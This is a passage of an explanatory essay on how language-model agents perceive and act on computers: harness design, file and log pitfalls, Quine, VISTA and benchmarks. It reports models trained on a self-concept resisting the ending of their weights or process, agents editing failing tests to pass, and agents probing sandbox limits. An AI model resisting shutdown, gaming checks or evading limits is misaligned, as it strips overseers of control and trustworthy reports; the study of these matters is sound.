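The fourth is learning from experience. An agent must be able to tell good outcomes from bad ones, which again requires grounding, and to move towards the good ones. Programs that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by trial and error show that moving towards good outcomes is possible without a body.

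Ma and Narayanan then imagine a language-model agent on a server. It uses files as memory, writes its own tools and has internet access. A cooperative person asks it to make a certain amount of money in a fixed time. The agent might sell code fixes or charge for small programs, work out which method brings the best return, and do more of that. The person transfers money and gets past websites' bot checks when the agent asks, but contributes no ideas.

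The thought experiment illustrates their view but doesn't test it, because they guarantee the agent's success by assuming that it works as well as it possibly could and that computing and energy are essentially free. The agent can also use someone else's body whenever a website requires a human.

Ma and Narayanan's argument depends even more on their definition of embodiment, "spatial presence in the physical world". They answer the objection that computers are physical objects by saying that the same computation can run on different hardware, so the hardware is not a property of the agent. But under Quick and colleagues' definition, an agent that senses a digital environment and changes it is embodied in that environment. The interaction that Ma and Narayanan require for understanding causes would then be a form of embodiment, and the claim in their title would be false even though the agent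 had not changed. Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that different definitions could lead to different conclusions.

Ma and Narayanan also concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems, because rich and consistent digital environments are hard to build. Some critics go further and argue that such environments can never carry enough information. Ma and Narayanan reply that digital signals can represent continuous ones and that human senses also have limited resolution. That may be a good defence of digital environments in general, but a language-model agent also has a bottleneck between the model and its harness.

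### The Cartesian cut

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) is about this bottleneck. The name alludes to René Descartes's division between mind and body, but the paper uses it to describe a software design and makes no claim about minds. The cut separates a learned core, the model, from an engineered runtime, made up of the harness and its tools. The two exchange only text in an agreed format.

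The engineered harness determines much of the agent's behaviour. It controls which tools are available, which actions need permission, what happens after a failed command, what to save and when to stop. The model can take these things into account only if they appear in its input. For example, if the shop's agent lacks the administrator rights to stop Apache, the model can't sense this internally the way a person can sense that their arm is weak. It can learn about the restriction only from a note or an error message in its input.

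A nervous system has no such divide. Circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem stabilise posture and breathing. Other loops select among competing actions, the cerebellum helps correct errors, and chemical signals adjust motivation and learning across the brain. The cortex makes predictions that influence these older circuits but do not replace them. Each layer has its own state and way of learning, and dense connections keep information about the body continuously available to the parts that make decisions, without it first having to be put into words.

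Brains evolved to control behaviour, with prediction helping them do it, whereas a language model learns to predict text before engineers connect it to tools. Learning prediction first works because much of the text comes from people controlling things. Programs and repair guides record solutions that worked and mistakes that people corrected, so the model does not have to discover them all by trial and error.

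The cut has drawbacks, though, because small changes to the harness, such as a different format for tool descriptions or saved notes, can change an agent's behaviour on the same task. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of SWE-agent, an early coding agent whose designers built special commands for a model to navigate, edit and test code. It solved 12.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test of software repair. That score is long out of date, but the designers' conclusion that the interface materially shapes behaviour still applies. A benchmark score therefore measures a model and its harness together. A poor harness can also hide a model's abilities until someone makes a minor fix, so the effects of an update are hard to predict.

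Calibration is another weakness of language-model agents. A model that learned mainly from records of other people's actions may describe a procedure fluently but have little basis for judging whether it will work on a particular machine. Its written reasons are not a reliable guide either, because they may not reflect the computation that produced the action. Training on the results of its own actions improves calibration.

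Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that people should not treat language-model agents as normal agents. The model receives descriptions of things instead of sensing them, which they call a form of "computational dualism". Some information may be lost in these descriptions, and an ambiguous one can change the situation to which the model responds.

However, the narrow channel makes agents easier to govern. Developers can put a checkpoint between a model and its actions, which nobody can do between a person's brain and hands. Every tool call leaves the model as text that ordinary software can read, so developers can log it, block it, limit how often it happens or run it in a sandbox without retraining the model.

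*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* places today's agents between two alternatives, bounded services and integrated agents. Bounded services would plan, forecast or check work, but leave action to people. They could still cause harm through bad advice, especially if people stopped questioning it. Integrated agents would learn to manage memory, choices and recovery from errors inside the model. They might cope better with changing surroundings, but would give outsiders fewer places to intervene.

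The paper predicts that agents will gradually become more integrated unless someone acts to prevent it. As developers train models on long sequences of tool calls, the models learn when to stop, retry or save a note, which the harness used to control. A sandbox can still limit what such an agent reaches, but the model increasingly determines how the agent responds to those limits, including whether it looks for ways around them.

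### How narrow is the channel?

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, so each token carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6, bits. If the harness adds 2,000 tokens of new text in one pass through the loop and the model returns 200, the model receives at most about 33,200 bits and returns at most about 3,320.

| Illustrative example | Tokens | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
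| Into the model | 2,000 | about 33,000 bits, or 4 kilobytes |
| Out of the model | 200 | about 3,300 bits, or 400 bytes |

Real text carries much less information, because some tokens are far more likely than others. A harness can return more than 2,000 tokens at a time, and some models accept images. Even so, a one-megabyte log file is 8 million bits on disk, about 240 times the input limit in this example. An agent has to choose what to read, as the shop's agent did when it requested only the last twenty log entries.

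Small outputs can have large effects, however. Two hundred tokens are more than enough for a command that deletes every file the account can reach, and enough for a script that requests the shop's front page every second and restarts nginx if there is no answer. The script would run without the model, a little like a spinal reflex. An agent can therefore build some of the fast control loops it lacks, though the model would receive no information from them unless it later read their output.

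Stepney describes two requirements for rich embodiment, bandwidth and varied behaviour. A busy printing daemon has high bandwidth but little variety in its behaviour, and the agent in this example is the opposite. It takes in a few kilobytes at a time, but there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible replies of 200 tokens, even if nearly all of them are gibberish.

### Where would the body end?

Measuring the channel between an agent and its environment requires knowing the boundary between them. Perrier and Bennett consider this a precondition for calling something an agent, and argue that language-model agents have trouble meeting it.

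Counting only the model is the narrowest option, but it leaves out everything specific to the shop, because the model keeps no state between calls and may be serving many other agents at once.

Engineers usually count the harness, the software around the model, as part of the agent. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and notes that the harness determines what the agent can perceive and how it acts. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) places an agent's identity in the state of this software, including the conversation, stored memory and retrieved documents. For example, an instruction to protect privacy can affect the next action only if it is in that state.

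*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) excludes the code that an agent is working on from the harness, but describes the boundary as "not always sharp". For example, an agent edits a notes file like any other file on the machine, but the harness then loads that file into the model's next session.

Dong and colleagues count everything an agent acts on as part of the environment. They make an exception for a robot's body because the agent can change it, for instance by choosing a different gripper. But the shop's agent can change its notes, its tools and Apache's settings, so by the same reasoning much of the server would be part of the agent.

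The kernel enforces the limits of a user account, which restrict what an agent can reach somewhat as a body restricts what a person can reach. However, coding agents often run under their owner's account. If the account counted as a body, such an agent would share it with the owner and the owner's email program.

Under Chen and Chen's definition, the host is the best candidate for the agent's body, because a full disk limits what the agent can do and a shutdown ends its run. The argument is weaker when the harness runs in one place and its commands take effect in another, as in Anthropic's newer service.

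The broadest option is to count everything an agent can reach over the network as its body. *An Eye for an 'I'* (Miller, 2025), a master's thesis in logic, considers whether a body must be in one piece, using smart-home devices that operate lights and televisions remotely as a test case. If remote control were enough to make something part of a body, the body of an agent with internet access would include every machine that accepted its requests.

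Miller also requires direct control over some objects. People move their hands directly and use them to move other things, but a language-model agent has no equivalent of a hand. Even reading a local file involves the harness and the kernel. Fetching a distant web page adds a network and another computer, but the difference is only one of degree, since the kernel on the agent's own host may also refuse a request.

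A model's account of what "I" refers to is also not fixed. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to say that "I" refers to one of five things: the model's weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. For each option, they used 1,200 short dialogues that expressed no wishes or value judgements. They then presented the models with proposals to end one of these things.

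On average, the models became more likely to reject the ending of whatever they had learned to identify with. The rejection rate rose by 45 percentage points for weights and 52 for the running process, but only 8 for the goal. In most of the other cases, the models became more willing to accept a change. The training affected their choices even though it did not specify what they should want. However, they were only choosing between options in written scenarios and could not prevent anything. None of the five identities was a server or a user account, but if the effect extends to these, a developer who trains an agent to regard a server as its body may get an agent that objects to leaving it.

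## How does an agent perceive a computer?

The shop's agent learned that Apache was using port 80 only because it ran a command that lists ports. An agent perceives almost everything through the results of tool calls, and each kind of result leaves something out.

### What each channel reveals and hides

An agent that reads a file learns exactly what text is on the disk at that moment, but not whether any program is using it. The web server nginx reads its configuration file only when it starts or when someone tells it to reload, so it can keep running on the old settings for weeks after an edit.

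A directory listing gives the names of files and, with the right options, their sizes, owners and modification dates. By default, `ls` leaves out every file whose name starts with a dot, a convention used to hide settings files.

Command output is what the program's author chose to print, usually for a human reader. Empty output is ambiguous, since `mv` prints nothing when it succeeds and `grep`, which searches files for text, prints nothing when it finds no match. Output can also be false. While testing coding agents, Li and colleagues found a tool that printed "deleted" when the harness had refused to run the command. They judged their results by inspecting the machine afterwards instead of trusting the output.

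When a process ends, it also returns an exit code from 0 to 255, where 0 conventionally means success. This clears up some of the ambiguity, since `grep` returns 1 for no match and 2 for an error such as an unreadable file. But an agent can easily lose the exit code. If it runs the shop's tests and pipes the output through `tail` to keep only the last five lines, the shell by default returns the exit code of `tail`, which is 0 even if every test failed.

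Logs are the best record of what happened while the agent was not looking. But they contain only the events a programmer chose to record, and most systems delete old entries to save space, so a missing entry doesn't prove that nothing happened.

A network reply shows how another machine answered one request from one place. An agent that tests an online shop by sending a request from the shop's own server may receive a perfect copy of the front page while a firewall blocks every customer. If no reply comes, the other machine may be off, overloaded or dropping the request, and the agent cannot tell which.

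Some agents also use a graphical desktop. A screenshot captures what a person would see, including pictures and layout, but nothing hidden behind another window or further down the page. Screenshots were also too large for early models. Hu and colleagues reported that most models at the time could only process images of about 224 by 224 pixels, while a common screenshot was 720 by 1,080. Shrinking the screenshot to fit leaves about one pixel in fifteen, which preserves the layout but loses small text and icons. Some developers therefore modified their models to handle larger images.

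Operating systems also provide a structured description of the screen, often called an accessibility tree, for screen readers and similar aids. It lists buttons, menus and text fields by name, so the model does not have to recognise them in a picture. But this relies on programmers having labelled their controls, and a chart may appear as one blank rectangle. An agent can also read a web page's HTML source code, which is often long and mostly irrelevant to the task.

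### Sensing by asking

An agent perceives a computer mostly by requesting information, whereas an animal's eyes and ears work even when it is not looking for anything, so a sudden movement can interrupt it. If a file changes and then changes back between two readings, the agent will not find out unless something logged the change. A harness can add information that the model did not request, and the Linux kernel can notify a program when a file changes, but someone has to set this up in advance for each thing worth watching. Etzioni and colleagues describe how users of Rodney, a 1990s softbot, could do this by requesting an action whenever a certain event occurred, such as sending mail when a colleague logged in.

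Everything an agent perceives becomes text or images in one context window, whereas animals have separate organs for light, sound and touch. The same window holds the owner's request and the model's own earlier output, which is one reason an agent can mistake a stranger's text for an instruction.

Even errors reach an agent as prose. When nginx tried to use port 80, the kernel returned error number 98, which an ordinary program can act on without interpretation. The model received only nginx's log entry and had to infer the problem from its wording. Li and colleagues consider this a general difference between agents and operating systems, which report failures as codes. Perrier and Bennett point out that small changes in wording can greatly change a model's output, so an agent may respond differently to two programs that failed for the same reason.

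Long output causes another problem, because an ordinary harness cuts or summarises a history that outgrows the context window. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (Xu, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes a system called VISTA that instead rejects a new result that will not fit and gives the model a short notice, so the model can free space or narrow its request. This is safer than a silent cut because the model has evidence that something is missing. However, VISTA cannot recover anything cut before the result reached it. If a website returned only the first page of its search results, VISTA stores an exact copy of that page but not the rest.

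### How the softbots reasoned about missing information

The softbots of the 1990s also had to work with partial information, and their designers dealt with part of the problem through logic.

Many earlier planning programs relied on closed-world inference. *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (Etzioni, 1997) defines this as concluding that a statement is false because it is absent from a knowledge base or cannot be derived from it. People do this when they conclude that no train runs at 3 a.m. because the railway timetable doesn't list one. But a softbot has never seen most of the files it could reach, so it would be wrong to conclude that they do not exist.

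Rodney therefore used the values true, false and unknown. This avoided false conclusions but made it hard to know when to stop looking. Etzioni and Weld give the example of a request to send some memos to "Mitchell at CMU" (Carnegie Mellon University). A softbot with a record of one Mitchell there cannot conclude that there is only one, but it could run `finger mitchell@cmu.edu`, which returned every Mitchell at the university, and then record that its list was complete.

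In *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994) built this idea into a planner for the softbot. The planner kept one database of facts and a second that recorded where the first was complete. They called the records in the second database local closed-world information, or LCW.

For example, `ls -a` lists every file in a directory, including the hidden ones. After running it in the directory `/tex`, the softbot stored the fact that `paper.tex` and `proofs.tex` were there. It also stored this formula in the second database:

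> LCW(parent.dir(*f*, /tex))

The formula means that for any file *f*, if *f* is in `/tex`, then the first database contains that fact. To find out whether a statement was true, the softbot followed three steps:

1. If the statement is in the first database, return the value stored there, true or false.
2. If it is not, but the second database covers it, return false.
3. Otherwise, return unknown.

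When asked whether a file called `foo` was in `/tex`, the softbot would find no record of it in the first database and find that the second covered the whole directory, so it would conclude that the file was absent. It did not have to store a fact for each of the infinitely many absent files.

The softbot also had to work out when it lost such knowledge. Compressing a file changes its length, so the softbot no longer knew the lengths of all the files in the directory, though it still knew their names. It also lost complete knowledge of the lengths when a file it had not measured was moved in. It kept that knowledge when a file was moved out, because it still knew the lengths of the remaining files.

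Golden and colleagues tested the method on 22 file searches and relocations, 13 of which were possible. With LCW, the softbot finished all 22 in 55 steps and 109 seconds of computing time. Without it, the softbot took 724 steps and 966 seconds, and ran out of time on eight problems. In a typical file search without LCW, it ran `ls` 16 times and `pwd`, which prints the current directory, six times for no benefit. LCW also let the softbot give up quickly on impossible tasks, because it could tell when there was nowhere left to look.

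A planner that knew when to look could still go wrong by changing what it was asked to find. If asked to find a file named `core-dump`, it might rename `paper.tex` to `core-dump` and report success. Etzioni and colleagues therefore marked some goals as "find-out", which required Rodney to check a fact without changing it. A coding agent makes the same mistake when it edits a failing test until it passes.

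Language-model agents usually have nothing like the second database. In the context window, the output of `ls` looks much like the output of `ls -a`, so the agent has to keep track of the fact that `ls` leaves out hidden files.

### When accurate readings mislead

Suppose the shop's owner asks the agent to move the website's files to a new directory and delete the old one. The agent runs `ls old` and gets three names: `index.html`, `images` and `prices.csv`. It copies them with `cp -r old/* new/` and lists both directories to check. The lists match, so the agent deletes the old directory, and the website stops working.

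The old directory also contained `.env`, a hidden file with the database password. `ls` did not list it and the `*` in the copy command skipped it, because both leave out names that start with a dot by default. The check missed the mistake because it left out hidden files too. Deleting the directory then deleted `.env` with everything else.

Every listing in this example was accurate, but the agent was wrong to infer that a file missing from the list was also missing from the directory. `ls -a` would have justified that inference, as long as the harness returned the whole list and nobody added a file afterwards.

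The second condition matters because readings go out of date. Golden and colleagues assumed that the world changed more slowly than their planner worked, and the softbot gave its stored facts expiry times for cases where that assumption failed. Text in a context window normally has no expiry time. If the agent reads `prices.csv` at 9:00, the owner raises the price of tea at 9:05, and the agent overwrites the whole file with its corrected version at 9:10, tea goes back to the old price.

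In tests of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, Li and colleagues changed a file after the agent had read it and before the agent wrote to it. Only Claude Code's own file-writing tool rejected a write based on an outdated reading, and a shell command in Claude Code could still overwrite the new version. But when a real model chose the actions, Li and colleagues' edit survived in all 99 valid runs, because the model read the file again or only added to the end. A different model might do neither and overwrite the edit.

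*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes results from TicToc, an earlier test of whether agents consider how old information is when deciding whether to fetch it again. Agents kept failing even when they had timestamps.

An agent that checks a value again may still get an old one. For each process, Linux provides a file that lists its environment variables, which are settings such as passwords and directory paths. The file shows their values from when the process started, so a value that the program sets later doesn't appear. Li and colleagues list this among the pitfalls that gave them false results before they corrected their tests.

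### Can an agent perceive itself?

An agent has no equivalent of proprioception, the sense that lets people feel where their arms are without looking, so it has to find out about itself with the same tools it uses for everything else.

An agent can check its permissions fairly easily. The command `id` prints the agent's user account and the groups that account belongs to. It does not show the harness's rules about which tool calls to allow. The agent can also trace the shell that runs its commands back to the harness that started it, but it cannot find the model among the host's processes if the model runs in a distant data centre.

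An agent may not get reliable information about the processes it started. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Code's tool for stopping a background task reported success and removed the task from its list while the process kept running. Gemini CLI identified tasks by the number of a wrapper shell instead of the program inside it. Codex stopped the right process every time. None of the three had a tool to report memory use or limits. An agent can check memory use with a shell command, but if the host runs out of memory, Linux chooses a process to kill by its own rules and may stop the agent in the middle of an action.

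Xu and colleagues tested whether models could judge the size of their own context. They call models "proprioceptively blind" to this size because the input contains the text but not its token count. They paused four models during long tasks and asked how large the whole context was, how large single blocks of text were, and how pairs of blocks compared. They asked with and without VISTA's dashboard, which lists each block's size and age and the space remaining.

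| Model | Typical error in total size, no dashboard | With dashboard | Pairs compared correctly, no dashboard | With dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 0% | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44% | 0% | 75% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 0% | 73% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 0% | 68% | 100% |

The zeros show only that a model can copy a number from its input. These models are also weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which might guess better. The information's effect on task performance is stronger evidence that it matters. On 75 long office-style tasks, Gemini 3 Flash solved 23% with an ordinary harness, 37% with VISTA's tools for storing and recovering text but no dashboard, and 51% with all of VISTA. Without the dashboard, the model didn't know which pieces of text were taking up the space. It stored text 255 times and retrieved it 57 times, compared with 69 and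 105 times with the dashboard.

Xu and colleagues also analyse this mathematically. Suppose a full context holds *n* blocks, one of which is *κ* times as large as each of the others and no longer needed. The agent must free that much space, and it will need all the small blocks later. If it has *I* bits of information about which block is the large one, the average number of small blocks it puts away by mistake is at least:

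> *κ* × [1 − (*I* + 1) / log₂((*n* − *κ*)/*κ*)], or zero if this is negative

Consider an agent with 1,000 blocks, one of them ten times the size of the others. If it has no information about sizes, it puts away at least 8.5 needed blocks on average, and 9.9 if it chooses at random. Identifying the large block takes only about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), less than a single token can carry. A tiny amount of information about itself can therefore save an agent a lot of work, but the harness has to provide it.

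Agents have no internal clock. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents how long they had spent on tasks they had just finished, the agents mostly read the time from the record of the run. With the full record, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. After the researchers removed timestamps and other clues about time, the factor rose to 5.38. For Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, it rose to about 2.6. Much of Sol's and Astra's error came from short science questions, and without those all three agents were within a factor of two.

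The agents were worse at predicting how long a task would take. All three gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, but the median run took 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. When given a time to work for, Astra finished within 5% of it in 63% of runs, while Fable did so in only 4%. In one run, Fable was asked to work on a hard question for 75 seconds. It thought for ten minutes before checking the clock, started counting from then, and answered after 15 minutes.

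### The false clock

An agent that gets the time from a tool depends on that tool being right. Li and colleagues tested this with the same three coding agents, all running the model GPT-6.1 Sol.

In the first test, a note contained a false date. One task involved renewing a certificate, a file that proves a website's identity until a set date. The other involved a change freeze, a period when nobody may deploy new software. The false date changed no decision in any of the 30 runs, because the agents ran `date`, which prints the date and time from the system clock.

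The researchers then had a tool return a false time, and the agents accepted it in all 15 runs. In 15 control runs, the tool returned the true time and the agents used the correct date, which confirms that they were taking the time from the tool. The samples are small. By the method Li and colleagues use for their 95% confidence intervals, 15 out of 15 is consistent with a true rate as low as about 80%, and none out of 30 is consistent with a true rate as high as about 11%.

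The agents treated the note as a claim and the tool's result as a measurement. This is usually sensible, because a note may be months old while a clock is normally right. But they trusted the result because it came from a tool, and did not check it against a second source. Li and colleagues point out that an agent without a shell has no second source.

An agent can check one tool only with another, whereas a person who doubts a thermometer can step outside and feel the cold. This is true whether the agent is checking the time or whether its surroundings are real, which some agents have misjudged. The second tool helps only if it doesn't share the first one's error. If someone sets the shop server's clock back a year, `date`, new log entries and the timestamps on new files will all give the same wrong date. The agent could discover this by requesting a page from almost any outside website,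 because web servers normally send the current date with the page.

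## How does an agent act, and how far does its reach extend?

An agent can check the date by requesting a page from an outside website, and with almost the same command it can place an order there. A computer does not separate sensing from acting the way a body separates eyes from hands. An action's effect depends on the program, machine or person that receives it.

### Kinds of action

Writing a file often has no further effect until a program reads it, as with nginx's configuration.

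Commands usually take effect at once and can do whatever the installed programs can do. Some start processes that keep running after the command returns, and others stop them. On Linux, `kill 1047` sends process 1047 a signal that lets most programs tidy up before they exit. `kill -9 1047` makes the kernel end the process immediately, so any data it held only in memory is lost.

The outcome of a network request depends on another machine. The agent's host sends text, and software elsewhere may return a page, charge a card or unlock a door.

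Agents can also operate a graphical screen. Hu and colleagues sort the operations into input, such as clicking and typing; navigation around the interface; and extended operations, which use outside tools and services. To press "Save", the model may have to find the button in a screenshot and give its coordinates. If a new window opens between the screenshot and the click, the click lands on that window instead. Some harnesses offer both a screen and a shell. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes one that clicks, drags and types in a virtual machine, and runs shell commands there to inspect files and execute scripts.

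Finally, an agent can write a program and use it as a tool. If the shop's owner often wants the stock list compared with the supplier's, the agent can save the steps as `check_stock.py` and run that each time instead of working through twenty commands. The script repeats the same steps every time, including any mistakes in them. It does not give the agent any new permissions, because the kernel runs it under the same account.

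### An agent as an ordinary process

Much agent software runs several agents inside one program, which has to keep them apart, divide time between them and pass messages among them. Ke (2026), in *Quine*, points out that operating systems have done all this for decades. Quine is a harness that runs each agent as a separate process. It maps four aspects of an agent onto POSIX, the standard that defines how Linux and similar systems run programs.

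The first is identity. An agent's identifier is its process number, and its boundary is the memory the kernel assigns to that process. The computer's hardware stops one agent from reading or changing another's memory unless they have arranged to share some.

Quine uses the five channels of an ordinary command-line program as its interface. The agent's instruction, which Ke calls its mission, follows the program's name on the command line and stays fixed during the run. The agent reads the material it works on from standard input, writes finished work to standard output and warnings to standard error, and returns an exit code when it stops.

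An agent's state has three layers, which last for different lengths of time. The conversation with the model is held in the process's memory and is lost when the process ends. Environment variables survive a restart, and each child agent receives its own copy of them. Files remain after every process has ended.

The lifecycle consists of creating a child process, replacing the program inside a process, and ending. The model controls these steps through three of its four tools:

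- `sh` runs a shell command and returns its output and exit code. Agents do most of their work with it.
- `fork` starts one or more child agents, each with its own mission and context window, and can wait for them to finish.
- `exec` replaces the running program, by default with a fresh copy of Quine.
- `exit` ends the run with a code.

In one trial, Ke gave an agent eight turns to search 1,000 files for any that did not contain random text. Eight turns were too few to inspect the files one by one, so the agent forked ten children, and some of them forked again. The search used 36 sessions across three levels.

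Only part of a Quine agent is a process, however. The harness is about 3,100 lines of code that an administrator can pause or kill like any other program, but the model is on a remote server. Ke's mapping therefore gives the harness a clear boundary but doesn't settle whether the model belongs inside it.

### A pipeline, step by step

Because Quine behaves like any other command-line program, people can put it in a pipeline, where each program's output becomes the next one's input. One of Ke's examples counts failed logins:

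```
cat server.log | ./quine "Extract lines indicating auth failures" | sort | uniq -c
```

The model chooses its own commands, but a run might go like this:

1. The shell starts all four programs and connects them. `cat` begins copying the log into the first connection.
2. Quine's harness puts the mission into the system prompt, the part of the model's input reserved for standing instructions. It adds a note that there is material to read but leaves the log itself out.
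3. The model calls `sh` with `cat <&3 > /tmp/log; head -n 50 /tmp/log`. Quine makes the incoming material available to shell commands on channel 3. This command saves it to a file and prints the first fifty lines, which the harness returns to the model.
4. In those lines, failed logins contain either "Failed password" or "Invalid user". The model calls `sh` again with `grep -E "Failed password|Invalid user" /tmp/log >&4`. Channel 4 leads to `sort`, so the matching lines go there without taking up space in the context window.
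5. The model calls `exit` with code 0, and the harness stops. `sort` now has all of its input, so it puts the lines in order and passes them to `uniq -c`, which merges identical neighbouring lines and counts them.

A person who knew the wording of the log could have used `grep` alone. The agent helps by working out the wording, but it can get this wrong without any error appearing. The model saw only the first fifty lines, so its pattern would miss an "authentication error" on line 9,000. Log entries usually begin with the time, so hardly any two are identical, and `uniq -c` will count most of them once each unless the agent removes the times. The exit code comes from `uniq`, so it can hide the agent's failure just as `tail` can hide a failed test.

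Another of Ke's pipelines chains three agents. The first lists the components that a code change affects, the second rates the risk of each, and the third writes a checklist for reviewers. No separate program coordinates them, and each agent receives only the text the previous one wrote, so a component the first agent overlooks will probably never reach the checklist.

### Restarting with an empty context window

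A Quine agent whose context window is nearly full can save a short note in an environment variable and call `exec`. The kernel clears the process's memory, including the conversation, and restarts the program with the same mission. The process number, environment variables and open channels carry over. Because the input channel stays open, the new conversation can continue reading where the old one stopped.

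Ke tried this on retrieval tasks, such as finding the sixth short essay about distance in a long conversation. On a conversation of 178,000 tokens, the agent restarted nine times. One saved note recorded that the agent had found four items and read about 100,000 tokens. The restarted agent knows about the earlier search only from this note, so if the note had recorded three items instead of four, the agent would have returned the seventh essay.

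Quine succeeded on all eight conversations that Ke tried. Loading the whole conversation into the model failed on five of them according to Ke's summary, but on six according to the detailed figures. Three of the failures were on conversations of only 4,000 to 7,000 tokens, so a lack of space is unlikely to explain them. Ke presents the runs as demonstrations that the design works and does not claim that Quine performs tasks better than other harnesses.

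Ke also describes two things that processes do not provide. The first is a view of the world fitted to the task. An agent fixing a bug needs logs and failing tests, while an agent planning a project needs deadlines and the names of the people responsible. If both run under the same account, the kernel lets them reach the same files, most of which are irrelevant to either. Permissions limit which files an agent can read but do not identify the ones relevant to its task. A parent agent can choose what to show its children, but Ke leaves a general mechanism to future work.

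The other is a way to revise past actions. People often try something, see it fail, and go back with a better idea. Restoring an old copy of the whole machine would undo an agent's changes, but it would also erase the harness's record of the attempt, so the agent might repeat the mistake. Ke wants "rollback without amnesia", which would undo the effects of an action but keep what the agent learned from it, and Quine does not offer this.

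### What can an agent undo?

Suppose the shop's agent makes three mistakes in one afternoon. It breaks the checkout page, deletes the order database, and emails every customer the wrong price for tea.

The checkout page is easy to repair if it is under version control, which keeps earlier versions of files. With Git, the most common such system, `git restore checkout.html` brings back the last saved version. The agent's context window still contains the failed edit, so for this file the agent has Ke's rollback without amnesia. But the command also discards any changes the owner made that morning and had not yet saved in Git.

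The database can be restored only if somebody made a backup. If the last backup ran at 3 a.m. and the agent deleted the database at 4 p.m., the shop loses thirteen hours of orders. The payment company still has its own records, but the shop has taken customers' money without knowing what they bought. If the agent's account could also delete the backups, there may be no backup to restore from.

The shop no longer controls the email once the customers' mail servers have accepted it. The agent can send a correction, but this does not remove the original email. Some customers may already have ordered tea at the wrong price, and the owner has to decide whether to honour it.

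Whether an action can be undone therefore depends less on the command than on which copies exist and who has already responded. Deleting `checkout.html` with `rm` is harmless when Git has a copy. Deleting `.env`, the hidden file with the database password, can be serious because programmers usually keep passwords out of version control. Even reading can be irreversible. A Quine agent can read its input channel only once, so if it reads part of a log without saving it, it cannot read that part from the channel again.

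Delay makes most mistakes harder to undo. If an agent breaks a shop's checkout page and restores it ten seconds later, the shop has probably lost no sales, but it may lose hundreds if the page stays broken for a weekend. A tool call looks the same to the model whether or not anyone can reverse its effects, so the agent has to check beforehand whether a backup exists.

### What determines an agent's reach?

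The account an agent runs under limits what it can do on the host. If the shop's agent runs as `www-data`, it can do little beyond what the web server needs, but if it runs as the owner, it can also read the owner's letters and tax returns.

An agent can use stored credentials to act on other machines. A password or an access key usually works for anyone who presents it. If `.env` also contains the shop's key for its payment company, the agent may be able to refund orders through that company's computers, even though it has no account there. Like the kernel, the company's software cannot distinguish the owner's requests from an agent's.

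An agent can use a credential only if it has a network route to the system that accepts it. A firewall might let the shop's server contact the payment company but not the computers in the back office. Many databases also accept connections only from particular machines, so a command from the shop's server would succeed even though the same command and password would fail from a stranger's laptop.

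The last factor is who or what receives the request. If the agent emails a supplier to order 500 mugs, people pack them and drive them to the shop. The agent has moved several hundred kilograms of pottery without any motors. A supplier may notice that the order is ten times the usual size and call the owner, whereas a label printer will print 500 labels without such a check.

These factors also compound. A file on the shop's server may contain a key to a second machine, which may hold keys to others. A list of the agent's permissions on its own host can therefore greatly understate its reach, and the owner may not know how far it extends. That reach can also shrink when a stranger changes a password, which is a reason not to count everything an agent can reach as its body.

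### Robots at the other end

An agent can send requests to an internet-connected robot, as it can to other machines. The MIT essay *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) compares a model in this role to the puppeteer of a robot body. The robot sends its sensor readings to the agent, and the agent sends back motor commands.

Most robots today run onboard software that engineers have adapted to each type of robot. Adapting it is slow, but it means that a robot becomes intelligent only when somebody decides to make it so. An agent in a data centre could use a car or a factory arm without this adaptation. Isola thinks a software update that exposes an existing device's sensors and motors could be enough to let agents use it. New abilities could then spread much faster through many kinds of robot. Isola expects that users will have to give permission, but warns that hackers might exploit the same connection.

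Researchers have long doubted that language models could fully control a robot, arguing that the models were too slow, reasoned poorly about space and understood too little about physical causes. Isola thinks newer models such as Fable and Astra are weakening these objections, but wrote in September 2026 that robots they controlled were still far less capable than those with dedicated systems.

Response time remains a problem. If a model takes three seconds to respond, a robot arm moving at half a metre per second travels a metre and a half before the next command arrives. The agent can order short movements and wait after each one, or leave fast corrections to software on the robot.

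Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a robotics test, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1, released about ten weeks earlier, and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. This is a large improvement in a short time, but Anthropic ran the test itself, and only in simulation. A real robot's mistakes are also harder to undo, since physical damage can't be restored from a backup.

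### How well do agents do computer work?

Terminal-Bench is a widely used test of command-line work. Each task gives an agent an instruction and its own computer environment, and tests then check the result. The 66 tasks in version 4.0 cover software, machine learning, science, operations, security, hardware and media, according to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*. Terminal-Bench's developers say the files that agents have to produce include database snapshots, machine-checkable proofs, designs for physical parts and music scores. The tests run in a separate container, which makes it harder for an agent to tamper with them. Agents have up to eight hours for each task.

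*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) tests how well agents work on a graphical desktop. Its 108 tasks use ordinary desktop programs and 31 websites that the researchers host, including imitation banks and email services. In one task, the agent must submit an expense claim by following a PDF guide, finding the correct amount in messy receipts, tracing the order through email and bank records, and filling in an old-fashioned web form. A new email changes the task while the agent is working, and the agent must also ask the user, simulated by another program, about one inconsistency. The tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

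Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, which also lists Terminal-Bench scores, and Anthropic give these leading results as of early December 2026:

| Test | Leading agent or model | Score | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
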